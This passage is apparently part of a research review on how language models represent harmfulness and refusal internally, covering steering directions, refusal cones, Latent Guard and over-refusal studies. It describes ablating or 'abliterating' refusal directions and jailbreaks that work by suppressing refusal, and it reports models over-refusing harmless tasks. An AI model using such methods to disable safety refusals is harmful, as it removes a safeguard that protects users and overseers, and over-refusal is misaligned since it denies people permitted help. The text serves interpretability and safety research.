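Premise 2 is therefore wrong about probabilities as a general rule, although it is a fair approximation for most of the prompts in these tests. The premise also rules out anything between refusal and full compliance within one answer, and that part is less accurate. Larsen labelled answers "partial" if they gave limited information with caveats. This label applied to 6.5% of answers from Qwen 3 8B and 14.4% from Gemma 3 12B. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones.

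A single number could produce all three responses if there were two thresholds instead of one. The model would refuse above the higher threshold, comply below the lower one and give a guarded answer in between. Whether models work this way is a guess, because Larsen studied only the text of the answers and not the activations behind them. Copyright may also be a special case, since a model can summarize a song or quote one line, and there is no equally obvious halfway point for a ready-to-send phishing email.

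Extra levels alone would not let the model provide the handout while refusing the email. A score of 0.36 for the whole phishing message could set the chance of a refusal, or how guarded the answer is, but it contains no information about which of the three parts is the problem. A message that asks for the email first and one that asks for it last could have the same score. Whether the model can get that information some other way depends on premises 3 and 4.

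## Whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal

The models in the 2024 experiments refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so a direction computed from those two groups could track harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. The distinction matters for mixed requests because a model whose only harm-related signal is "refuse" has little information about what to leave out. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by adding prompts that the models wrongly answered or refused.

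### Why mistakes are informative

Suppose the first number in a two-number activation measured harmfulness and the second measured refusal. Four groups of prompts might then look like this:

- harmful and refused: (5, 5)
- harmless and answered: (0, 0)
- harmful but answered: (5, 0)
- harmless but refused: (0, 5)

A researcher who has only the first two groups, refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, gets a difference in means of (5, 5), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. Projecting onto that direction separates the two groups, with scores of 7.1 and 0, but gives both kinds of mistake the same score of 3.5. The projection therefore can't distinguish a phishing request that the model answered from a yoga question that it refused. The researcher would have to compare them on other axes to find out that the direction combines two quantities.

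The entries of real activations aren't labeled, so Zhao's group looked for harmfulness and refusal at two different tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token, which is at the end of the decision position. The model has the whole instruction available at both. The group chose these tokens because it had earlier found that the models refused far fewer harmful instructions when it deleted the template tokens that follow the instruction. Refusal therefore seems to form within those few tokens, at least in some cases.

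At each position, the researchers located the cluster of refused harmful prompts and the cluster of answered harmless prompts. They then checked which cluster the mistakes fell closer to. One of their scores for an activation x is

cos(x, refused harmful) − cos(x, answered harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A high score groups the prompt with the harmful prompts that the model refused.

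| Group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The prompts the model handled wrongly were grouped with prompts of the same harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but with prompts that got the same behavior by the end of the template. All of these prompts were plain instructions, with no jailbreak wording (text designed to get around a model's refusals).

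The first result is quite specific to one token. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the longer forum write-up by the same group, also covers the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last instruction token was the only one where the prompts behind both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

### Two other explanations for the clusters

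One objection, which the write-up itself raises, is that the last template token may also track harmfulness, and the model may have misclassified some prompts by that point. A harmful prompt that the model took to be harmless would land in the harmless cluster and get an answer, while a harmless prompt that it took to be harmful would land in the harmful cluster and be refused. Clustering can't rule this out, because misclassification and a separate refusal signal would produce the same clusters.

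The other, more mundane explanation concerns the last instruction token. A token's activation depends heavily on which token it is. If the harmful prompts in a dataset end in a full stop and the harmless ones end in a word, a "harmfulness" direction taken at that position may largely distinguish full stops from words.

Common datasets have this flaw. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that all AdvBench prompts ended in punctuation, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts. Both datasets were among the sources used to compute the 2024 refusal directions. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two sets almost perfectly. Punctuation could also produce the results in the first column of the table above if the harmful prompts, answered or refused, shared an ending that the harmless ones lacked.

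The harm signal remains when the final punctuation is removed from prompts. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts stripped this way. Averaged over 12 small models, a fresh harmful prompt scored higher than a fresh benign one about 98% of the time. The benign prompts included the ones in *XSTest* that only sound dangerous, and these were no harder to distinguish from harmful prompts than ordinary Alpaca tasks were. It is therefore unlikely that punctuation or alarming vocabulary explains the whole signal. The result doesn't show how much a particular direction reflects harm if it was taken at the last instruction token with the punctuation left in.

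### The reply-inversion test

Changing the activations is a better test of what a direction does. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference in means at the last instruction token. When they added it to harmless instructions, Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models began to refuse them. But adding the refusal direction has the same effect, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out that the harmfulness direction is a second refusal direction.

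The reply-inversion test sets up a situation in which "this request is harmful" and "I refuse" call for opposite words. It has three steps:

1. Put the instruction into a fixed question. The prompt states what the user wants to do, asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Record the normal answer. For making a cake it is "No", and for making a bomb it is "Certainly".
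3. Add or subtract one of the directions and record the answer again.

In ordinary chat, "Certainly" tends to open a helpful reply, while "No" is close to a refusal. Here a harmful request calls for "Certainly". (One sentence in the forum write-up has the expected answers the wrong way round, as a reader pointed out.) The slides from Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | Normal answer | Change to the activations | New answer |
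|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The first row matters most for understanding the harmfulness direction. If that direction only pushed the model toward words of refusal, the answer for the cake should have stayed at "No". It also can't just push the model toward agreeable words, because it produces refusals in ordinary chat. An effect on how the model classifies the request would explain both results.

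The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was "No" both before and after steering, as it would be if the steering had been too weak to have any effect. The bomb example is stronger evidence. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding more of it should have left the answer as "Certainly", but the model instead denied that a bomb request could cause harm.

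The test is stronger evidence than the clusters because adding the two directions had opposite effects on the answer. If the misclassification explanation were right, both directions would represent harmfulness, so adding either one should push the answer toward "Certainly".

The test is less decisive about what the refusal direction represents. Zhao and colleagues say that steering along it generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged and triggers refusal wording directly. But in the bomb example, steering changed the model's one-word answer, which is the test's only evidence of that judgment. Steering may have changed the judgment itself or only the answer. The cake example fits the second reading better, but the test can't distinguish the two.

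A reader commenting on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a related objection. The reader argued that answering "No" to a question about harm is not refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer, so perhaps the refusal direction had not caused refusal at all. One of the researchers replied that the "refusal rate" plotted for this test is the rate of "No" answers, and that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. On this view, the direction makes the model produce words that express refusal, and the context determines which ones. If the prompt did not prescribe the two words, the researcher expected some replies to decline to answer and others to say something like "No".

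That reply is relevant to premise 4. A direction that favors refusing words need not make the model decline everything in the message, because those words could in principle apply to only one item. For example, "No, a cake is harmless" does not refuse the whole conversation. But the test used one-word answers, so it can't show whether the effect would be limited to one part of a longer reply.

### An attempt to replicate it

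A reply-inversion result, like Leung's replication in section 2, needs a comparison with random directions of the same size. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* made this comparison, with mixed results.

In the paper's first runs, adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama 3.1 8B. With the sizes matched and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and, if anything, pushed them toward "safe". The paper therefore bases its causal claim on Qwen alone.

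This failure was on a close relative of a model that Zhao's group tested, and the two studies built their directions from different prompts. Steering results are also sensitive to the layer and strength used. The failure therefore doesn't refute the original test, but reply inversion currently supports a separate harmfulness direction only in some models, not in chat models generally. Even for Qwen, two thirds of the replies stayed the same.

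### What a low cosine does and doesn't show

People often cite the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions as evidence that they are separate. In Llama 2, Zhao's group found a cosine similarity of about 0.1, or 84 degrees. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found 0.16, or 81 degrees, in GPT-OSS 20B, where the harm reading also separated harmful from harmless requests very cleanly. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions diverge in certain layers across five model families.

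These values are small, but even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in the activations of OLMo 3 7B have a typical cosine of about 0.012. If the random directions follow the spread of real activations, which is wider along some axes than others, 95% of the cosines fall below 0.07. Both 0.1 and 0.16 are above that level, which suggests a slight overlap.

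A bigger problem is that the harmfulness and refusal directions come from different tokens. Activations at the end of an instruction and at the end of a template differ in many ways unrelated to harm or refusal. Llorente-Saguer showed how much this can matter by computing two directions in four chat models from the same harmful and benign prompts, with the same labels. One used the last template token, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and the other took the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens. These two directions were 73 degrees apart on average.

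Each direction also still separated the prompts well when Llorente-Saguer tested it on the other's activations. In the toy example, the horizontal and vertical axes are also perpendicular, and each separates (5, 5) from (0, 0). A wide angle is therefore compatible with either two concepts or one concept that appears differently depending on where the researcher measures it. Llorente-Saguer leaves that question open and says that answering it would take causal experiments such as Zhao's.

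*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* built harmfulness and refusal directions at the instruction token of GPT-OSS and found a cosine of 0.977 between them after rescaling. But it built them from overlapping sets of prompts, which made a high cosine almost inevitable, and the paper itself calls the agreement close to tautological. Without harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses, the cosine is little evidence for or against separate representations.

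### Harm readings without refusal

If a model represented harmfulness and refusal as a single signal, anything that removed refusal should also remove the representation of harmfulness. Researchers have tested this in several ways.

The method of Arditi and colleagues can permanently remove the refusal direction from a model's weights, and people have published many such "abliterated" models. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts were as easy to detect in these models as in the original chat models, with scores within 0.003 of each other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Base models, which haven't had chat or safety training, gave similar scores, so models acquire much of this information before developers train them to refuse. In three of the four model families, a direction fitted on the base model worked almost as well on the chat version. In the fourth family, Gemma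 3, the direction had rotated by 73 degrees, but a new direction fitted on the chat version worked well.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained a model to accept harmful instructions and found that the harm reading hardly changed. They then used the clusters to score jailbreak prompts for harmfulness and for refusal. They call these scores the model's "beliefs", but each score only measures which cluster the activation is nearer to. The refusal scores fell below zero across the jailbreaks, on the side of answered prompts, but the harmfulness scores stayed high for some of them. Those jailbreaks seem to have worked by suppressing refusal rather than by disguising the request.

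Later work on attacks also suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined attacks spread over several messages and found that, in most settings, directions from the instruction tokens separated the prompts better than directions from the template tokens did. The paper calls the two representations "partially distinct", which seems about right. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) concludes that a model can keep representing harmfulness while the step that writes the refusal is delayed.

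These results show that models contain information about harmfulness, and that this information can remain after refusal is gone. They don't show that a model still uses it. Harmfulness can be read almost perfectly from an abliterated model's activations, even when the model writes the phishing email.

### Harmfulness varies by category more than refusal does

Zhao's group also computed harmfulness and refusal directions for separate risk categories. The harmfulness directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did, so they carry more information about the type of risk.

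The researchers suggest that this might help explain why a model fine-tuned to accept unsafe requests in one area becomes less safe in many others. If fine-tuning acts mainly on the shared refusal signal, it would weaken refusal everywhere, whatever happens to the separate harm representations. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

*Harmfulness directions in Olmo 1*, an exploratory post on how these directions develop during training, also found that subcategories of harm share a structured region rather than converging on one direction. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect when used to steer the finished chat model, and those from after pretraining steered it much better. The post warns that high detection scores can come from superficial cues in the wording unless researchers test on differently constructed prompts, a more general form of the full-stop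 problem.

Category information could help with some mixed requests. If a message asked for a phishing email and for help with a medical question, a reading of "fraud" would at least point toward the email. It would be much less useful for the message in section 1, where the explanation, the staff handout and the fraudulent email are all about phishing. "Fraud" describes the topic of all three, so it doesn't distinguish the email as the one somebody could send to a victim.

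### Latent Guard and over-refused prompts

Zhao and colleagues used the model's internal representation of harmfulness to build a classifier, Latent Guard, which doesn't need a separate safety model. It labels a prompt according to which cluster the activation at the end of the instruction falls in, regardless of whether the model goes on to refuse.

Latent Guard is naturally suited to prompts that models wrongly refuse. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer. If its activation at the last instruction token falls among those of harmless prompts, Latent Guard labels the request harmless, while a classifier based on the refusal direction would label it harmful. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was particularly effective at identifying such cases. It also did well on jailbreaks that use persuasion, correctly classifying 75% of them with Qwen2,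 compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3.

On Llorente-Saguer's benchmark, by contrast, Latent Guard caught 58% of harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 93%, at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. That benchmark contains plainly worded requests and no persuasion attacks, so Latent Guard may be most useful where a model's refusals have gone wrong, and less useful as a general filter. Its results on over-refused prompts matter here mainly because they show that a model can hold the information needed to answer a request and still refuse it.

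The guard only labels the prompt, so something else would have to correct the refusal by making the model answer. The label also covers the whole prompt, as the labels in *GuardPhish* do, so either label would be wrong about part of the three-part phishing message.

### One harm reading for the whole message

The evidence for separation is fairly good. The clusters and the wide angles could have other explanations, but reply inversion is harder to explain otherwise where it works, and the harm reading persists in models that no longer refuse. A chat model can therefore hold harm-related information that its refusal signal does not contain. This removes one reason for accepting premise 4, that nothing but the refusal signal could affect which parts of a request the answer fulfils.

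The case against Premise 1 is weaker. The harmfulness direction can cause refusals, but it may do so by raising the refusal signal. The model would then have two representations but only one direct control over refusal. Researchers could test this directly by adding the harmfulness direction while ablating the refusal direction. If the model then answered harmless requests normally, harmfulness would be acting through the refusal direction. If it still refused them, harmfulness would have another way to cause refusal.

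All of these studies measure harmfulness only once per request, which is a problem for component-level refusal. Like the single refusal score in section 3, one measurement can't show which part of the phishing message is harmful. Llorente-Saguer's method of combining tokens has the same limitation, because it keeps only the largest value of each entry and discards where in the message that value occurred.

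One could instead take a reading at the end of each part of the request. A token's activation can't depend on later tokens, so the reading after "write a handout for staff training" would not reflect the email if the email came afterwards. But the last instruction token was the only position near the end of the prompt that tracked harmfulness in all of Zhao's models, and the end of a clause in the middle of a message may not work as well. Even if it did, the model would still have to use those separate readings when it wrote each part of the answer, and the over-refused prompts show that it can fail to use even a single correct reading.

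## Whether several refusal directions amount to several controls

Several refusal directions may not amount to several controls. They seem to contradict premise 1, which holds that one direction controls refusal, but they could be redundant, each triggering the same refusal, just as switches at the top and bottom of a staircase work the same lamp. They could also be separate controls that produce different answers. Only separate controls would help a model write the staff handout while declining the phishing email.

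Redundancy is easy to get. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two numbers in an activation add up to more than 6.

| Request | Change | Activation | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | none | (5, 5) | 10 | refuses |
| Harmful | remove first number | (0, 5) | 5 | answers |
| Harmful | remove second number | (5, 0) | 5 | answers |
| Harmless | none | (1, 1) | 2 | answers |
| Harmless | add 5 to first number | (6, 1) | 7 | refuses |
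| Harmless | add 5 to second number | (1, 6) | 7 | refuses |

Both axes are refusal directions as defined in section 1, and they are at right angles, but the model has only one control, the sum. Counting directions or measuring the angles between them therefore can't show whether a model has separate controls. To find out, researchers have to compare the answers the directions produce or trace their effects through the model.

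### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started from a random vector and adjusted it, rather than averaging activations. They kept adjusting it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it stopped the model from refusing harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones.

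They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Take N basis vectors b₁, …, b_N, all at right angles to each other. The cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

In a refusal cone, each of these mixtures is also a refusal direction. The λs can't be negative because subtracting a basis vector would work against refusal. In the toy model above, the quarter of the plane between the two axes is a two-dimensional refusal cone.

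The group found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, and sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that they worked. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. Larger models may have more room for distinct directions, since an activation has 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

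This rules out the idea that each model has exactly one refusal direction. It doesn't show that a model with a five-dimensional cone has five controls, because the toy model has a two-dimensional cone but only one control.

### Why directions at right angles can still interact

If two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix them. Suppose the next layer of the toy model replaces the first number with the sum of both. The activation (5, 5) then becomes (10, 5). If a researcher sets the second number to zero before that layer, the activation is (5, 0) both before and after it, so the first number ends up at 5 instead of 10.

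Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They constructed a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

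where x is the activation at that layer. In other words, ablating one direction does not change how strongly the activations express the other.

The group added this condition to the search and found several directions that roughly satisfied it. Ablating each one reduced refusals more than ablating a random direction did, although the effect weakened with each further direction. Ablating several together reduced refusals more than ablating one. Combining differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

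This evidence doesn't establish that several refusal directions amount to several controls. Representational independence shows that two signals don't disturb each other on the way, but they may still end up in the same place, as two doorbell buttons with separate wires can ring the same bell. The larger combined effect is also compatible with a single control. The toy model has only one, yet removing one number lowers the sum by 5 and removing both lowers it by 10.

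The researchers point out that they optimized every direction toward the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. This limitation is quite serious because the model wrote those answers when the researchers added or removed the original difference in means, so the search rewarded each new direction for reproducing the old one's effects. A direction that made the model decline one item and fulfil the rest would have scored badly. The study is good evidence that many directions can trigger the same refusal, but it could hardly have found directions that lead to different answers.

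### Following the effect through the model

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested redundancy more directly. They obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by three methods: the difference in means, training on example responses, and training on pairs of responses that differ in whether they refuse. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

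The team then treated each model as a network of components and estimated how much of the steering effect each connection carried. A circuit here is a set of connections that carries at least 85% of the effect, which took about a tenth of all connections. The vectors had low cosine similarities, but their circuits largely overlapped, with roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections also appearing in the larger one.

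The researchers also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, since overlap alone doesn't prove that two circuits function the same way. They steered with one vector but let its effect pass only through the circuit they had found for another. Most of the effect remained, while random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10% of it.

The vectors can differ so much because most of their entries hardly matter. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of the entries to zero and keep most of the effect, and the methods agreed on a small set of important entries. The rest can vary freely and lower the cosine. (Siu and colleagues, in section 3, needed about half the entries, so the exact share seems to depend on the model and the method.)

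The researchers also froze the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. This weakened steering by only 8.83%, so the vectors don't work mainly by changing which parts of the prompt the model draws on. That makes it less likely that they single out one part of a request.

This is the clearest case of redundancy in the literature, but its scope is narrow. All three vectors had the same purpose, and the team applied them at the same layer. Directions taken from different kinds of refusal might still act through different pathways in the model.

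### Several triggers for one refusal

A fire alarm can have one bell and a detector in every room. If someone removes the kitchen detector, a fire in the kitchen no longer rings the bell, but a fire in the bedroom still does. Each detector controls whether the alarm responds to a fire in its own room, even though all the detectors ring the same bell.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further to refuse disguised harmful requests, including ones framed as fiction or role-play, and compared its activations before and after. They approximated each new activation as Wx + b, where x is the old one. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I captures the change apart from a constant shift. They split W − I into orthogonal directions, ordered by how much each contributes to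 the change.

The dominant direction predicted whether the model refused, and it responded mainly to harmful subject matter. Several smaller directions responded to how the request was framed. One responded to words like "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" and tended to lower activation along the dominant direction in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and tended to raise that activation.

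Removing one of the small directions stopped the model from refusing one style of disguised request, though it still refused the others. Removing the dominant direction eliminated refusal altogether. The small directions therefore seem to detect particular styles of request, while the dominant one seems to trigger the refusal itself. This gives the small directions a limited form of separate control, since they affect which prompts trigger a refusal but not how much of the answer the refusal covers.

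Pan and colleagues also found that directions other than the dominant one could predict refusal and suggested that a whole subspace may represent it. That evidence is weaker, because they picked the best predictor out of 100 candidates at each layer, and a direction can predict refusal without controlling it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal under steering

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or policy. Four others cover requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, and requests that are impossible to settle. The eleventh is labeled "over-refusal", although according to the appendix its refusal examples come from prompts that *XSTest* marks as unsafe.

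The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. In Gemma, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or 66 to 53 degrees. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were much closer, with a cosine of 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular to the one from *XSTest*. Different samples from the same category gave nearly identical directions, so the angles between categories are not just noise.

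The team then steered each model along each direction. Their 200 test prompts were half harmful and half benign, and the unsteered models had refused half of each group. With strong steering along any of the directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the benign ones. The other models mostly behaved the same way. One exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left both refusal rates close to 50%.

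Results at lower strengths show more variety. The table gives Gemma's refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts, in that order.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |
| Unsupported requests | 89% / 22% | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% | 99% / 96% |
| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
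| Help with crimes | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

At a strength of 30, refusals of benign prompts range from 38% to 82%. By 100, all the directions have nearly converged. (The starting point is unclear. The appendix puts both rates at 50% without steering, yet benign refusals at strength 10 are well below that.)

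The researchers describe the refusal directions as sharing one control knob. If the directions did nothing else, they would differ only in how far a given strength turns that knob. A strong push along a weak direction would then produce the same pair of refusal rates as a gentle push along a strong one. The Gemma results provide little evidence on this, because the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts is already near the maximum at strength 10.

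Llama's results at low strengths are more informative. The crime direction raised refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 60% and of benign prompts from 26% to 31%. The direction for incomplete requests raised refusals of benign prompts almost as much, to 30%, but refusals of harmful prompts only to 46%. The directions therefore seem to differ in selectivity as well as strength, although with 100 prompts in each group the evidence is only suggestive.

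The scoring could also hide differences between answers. WildGuard, the classifier used to label each response as a refusal or not, matched the human label for 96% of responses on which three annotators agreed, but the disputed responses matter more here. In one, the model says it can't give specific advice on bed bugs, then offers general information. In another, it asks what kind of food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant. WildGuard labeled both as refusals, so a refusal rate near 100% may include some partly helpful answers.

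### Different reasons for the same refusal

The directions differed most clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. The team steered Gemma on 25 harmful prompts it already refused and sorted the new refusals by the reason given. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's nature or abilities. With the general safety direction, every refusal cited harm or ethics. The direction for incomplete requests mostly made Gemma say it didn't understand. Llama's refusals were more mixed.

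One of the prompts asks how to steal money from an old lady. Depending on the direction, Gemma replies that stealing is wrong, that an AI has no body to steal with, or that it doesn't know what the user means. None of these replies helps the user.

These effects could come from the topics of the prompts behind each direction, so the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. They then rebuilt the directions and steered Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing the limits of its abilities rose from 6 to 26. Rewriting safety prompts as unclear requests had no such effect. So the reason the model gives for refusing can be partly separated from the topic, at least in some cases.

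Control over the model's reason for refusing is not very useful for the phishing message. The model could decline all three parts because fraud is illegal or because it can't send emails, and the staff would have no handout either way.

### A shared core in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of small network that supplied the refusal feature in section 3, rewrites each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary. Leaving out a constant, it approximates an activation x as

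x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and each z says how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps almost all of the z values at zero, so that a handful of features describe each activation. Ideally each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognize. The dictionaries for Gemma in this study have 16,384 features per layer.

For each refusal category, the researchers scored every feature by how much more often it was active for refused harmful prompts than for answered benign ones. A feature active for 80% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the benign ones would score 0.7. They averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and steered with that average, which again raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. Steering with random features had much weaker effects.

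They also compared the top 1,000 features across categories and described a shared core plus a tail of features specific to a few categories. A language model labeled core features with phrases like "harmful content requests" and tail features with phrases like "visual art request". These labels are not very reliable, because the same feature could get quite different labels depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

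The size of the core is also in doubt. The paper reports 893 features common to all 11 lists at layer 20. But its pairwise comparison shows that two of the lists share only 767, and the features common to all the lists can't outnumber those common to any two of them. The other two layers have the same problem.

Even so, any two lists at layer 20 share between 767 and 977 features, compared with about 61 expected by chance. Some of that overlap may be uninformative features, which would fill the rest of each list if fewer than 1,000 features distinguish refused from answered prompts. The most natural interpretation is still that the lists share a substantial core of informative features, which would explain why such different directions have such similar effects.

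### Ablation results that don't match

The paper's evidence from ablation is harder to interpret. According to the main text, safety refusals collapsed when the researchers removed a safety direction. In the underlying results, Gemma went from refusing every prompt to refusing 0% to 15% in each safety category and 34% to 45% in each category concerned with ability or missing information. This suggests that "I can't" refusals depend partly on something other than that direction.

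The summary table in the main text gives very different results. On one pooled set of prompts, the general safety direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 12.5% of Qwen's and 14.1% of Llama's. The change of test set can't easily explain the gap, because both sets contain safety prompts that Gemma had refused. The two results probably concern different directions. On the pooled set, a direction built from a filtered set of 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts removed 96% of Gemma's safety refusals and 25% of its other refusals, which is much closer to the first result.

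The table's last row has a similar problem. It is labeled as a mix of prompts from all 11 categories and lists 70% to 87% of refusals removed, but in the detailed results those figures belong to other recipes. Mixes of the kind described removed between 27% and 46% on average, so they are much weaker evidence for a universal refusal component than the main text implies.

If the pooled results are right, most of the category directions are not refusal directions in the full sense of section 1. In Gemma, all 11 induced refusal when added, but 10 of them removed less than 5% of refusals when ablated. Those 10 are sufficient for refusal but not necessary, as one would expect if they were extra ways to trigger the same response.

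### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Categories that differ in topic and wording make it hard to tell how much of the angle between two directions has to do with refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, dealt with this by writing 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One set asks for four phone numbers:

| | Model should refuse | Model should answer |
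|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | a character in an invented novel | the Library of Congress |
| "I won't" | a named neighbor | the building's management office |

They kept only sets where all six models refused the first column and answered the second. The models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with and without extra training in both kinds of refusal.

For each kind, the researchers averaged the difference between the refused prompts and their answered counterparts. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the model, and 0.71 for Gemma 2 9B. In the 11-category study, the same model's general safety direction had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four directions for ability and missing information. Differences between the prompts may therefore explain much of the gap between the lower cosines and 0.71.

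Choosing the best layer raises the figure somewhat, and the matching may raise it too. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts mention a person and both answered prompts mention an institution. If many sets share this pattern, part of the similarity between the two directions would reflect the difference between people and institutions rather than refusal.

Son and colleagues then split each direction, scaled to length one, into a part along the line midway between the two and a leftover part specific to its kind of refusal. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers add no new evidence, because they follow from the cosine c:

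common part = √((1 + c)/2), specific part = √((1 − c)/2)

For c = 0.79, the formulas give a common part of 0.95 and a differing part of 0.32. For c = 0.70, they give 0.92 and 0.39. Even two directions at right angles would have a common part of 0.71.

A test with classifiers is more informative. A classifier trained to separate "I won't" prompts from their answered counterparts was 80% to 86% accurate on "I don't know" prompts, where chance is 50%. One trained on "I don't know" prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on "I won't" prompts. The researchers infer that "I won't" safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while "I don't know" refusals have a larger component of their own. The same imbalance appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

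They call their view "commit-then-specify", meaning that a shared component commits the model to refusing and later layers specify the grounds. The difference between the two kinds became pronounced only in the last few layers. When the researchers translated the final-layer directions into vocabulary, the shared direction corresponded to words like "sorry", and the contrast between the two kinds separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

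"Later" here refers to layers, not sentences. All the measurements come from the last token of the prompt, so they don't show that the content of the whole answer is already determined at that point. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, which may exaggerate how suddenly the difference appears.

Steering changed the stated reason in this study as well. Adding the part specific to "I don't know" made refusals sound more like a lack of information, and adding the part specific to "I won't" made them sound more like a safety concern. The evidence is a set of example answers to one matched pair, not a count over many prompts. The researchers also caution that each specific part may not be an independent mechanism, and that their keyword-based refusal score doesn't measure partial compliance.

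### Over-refusal as a possible separate control

Requests that combine a legitimate task with alarming text offer a better candidate for a separate control. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as analyzing the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about chlorine gas into French. The model sometimes refuses these harmless tasks. These prompts are closer to mixed requests than most prompts in this literature, although the right response is still to do the whole task.

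In the activations, the wrongly refused prompts lay close to answered prompts for the same task rather than in a separate region. The over-refusal direction also differed from task to task, and the average of these directions had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The 11-category study compared refused benign prompts with answered ones in Gemma and found an even lower cosine, about 0.1.

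Ablating the ordinary refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. Steering adapted to each task removed the mistaken refusals entirely and preserved more of the correct ones. This could not have happened if both kinds of refusal always rose and fell together.

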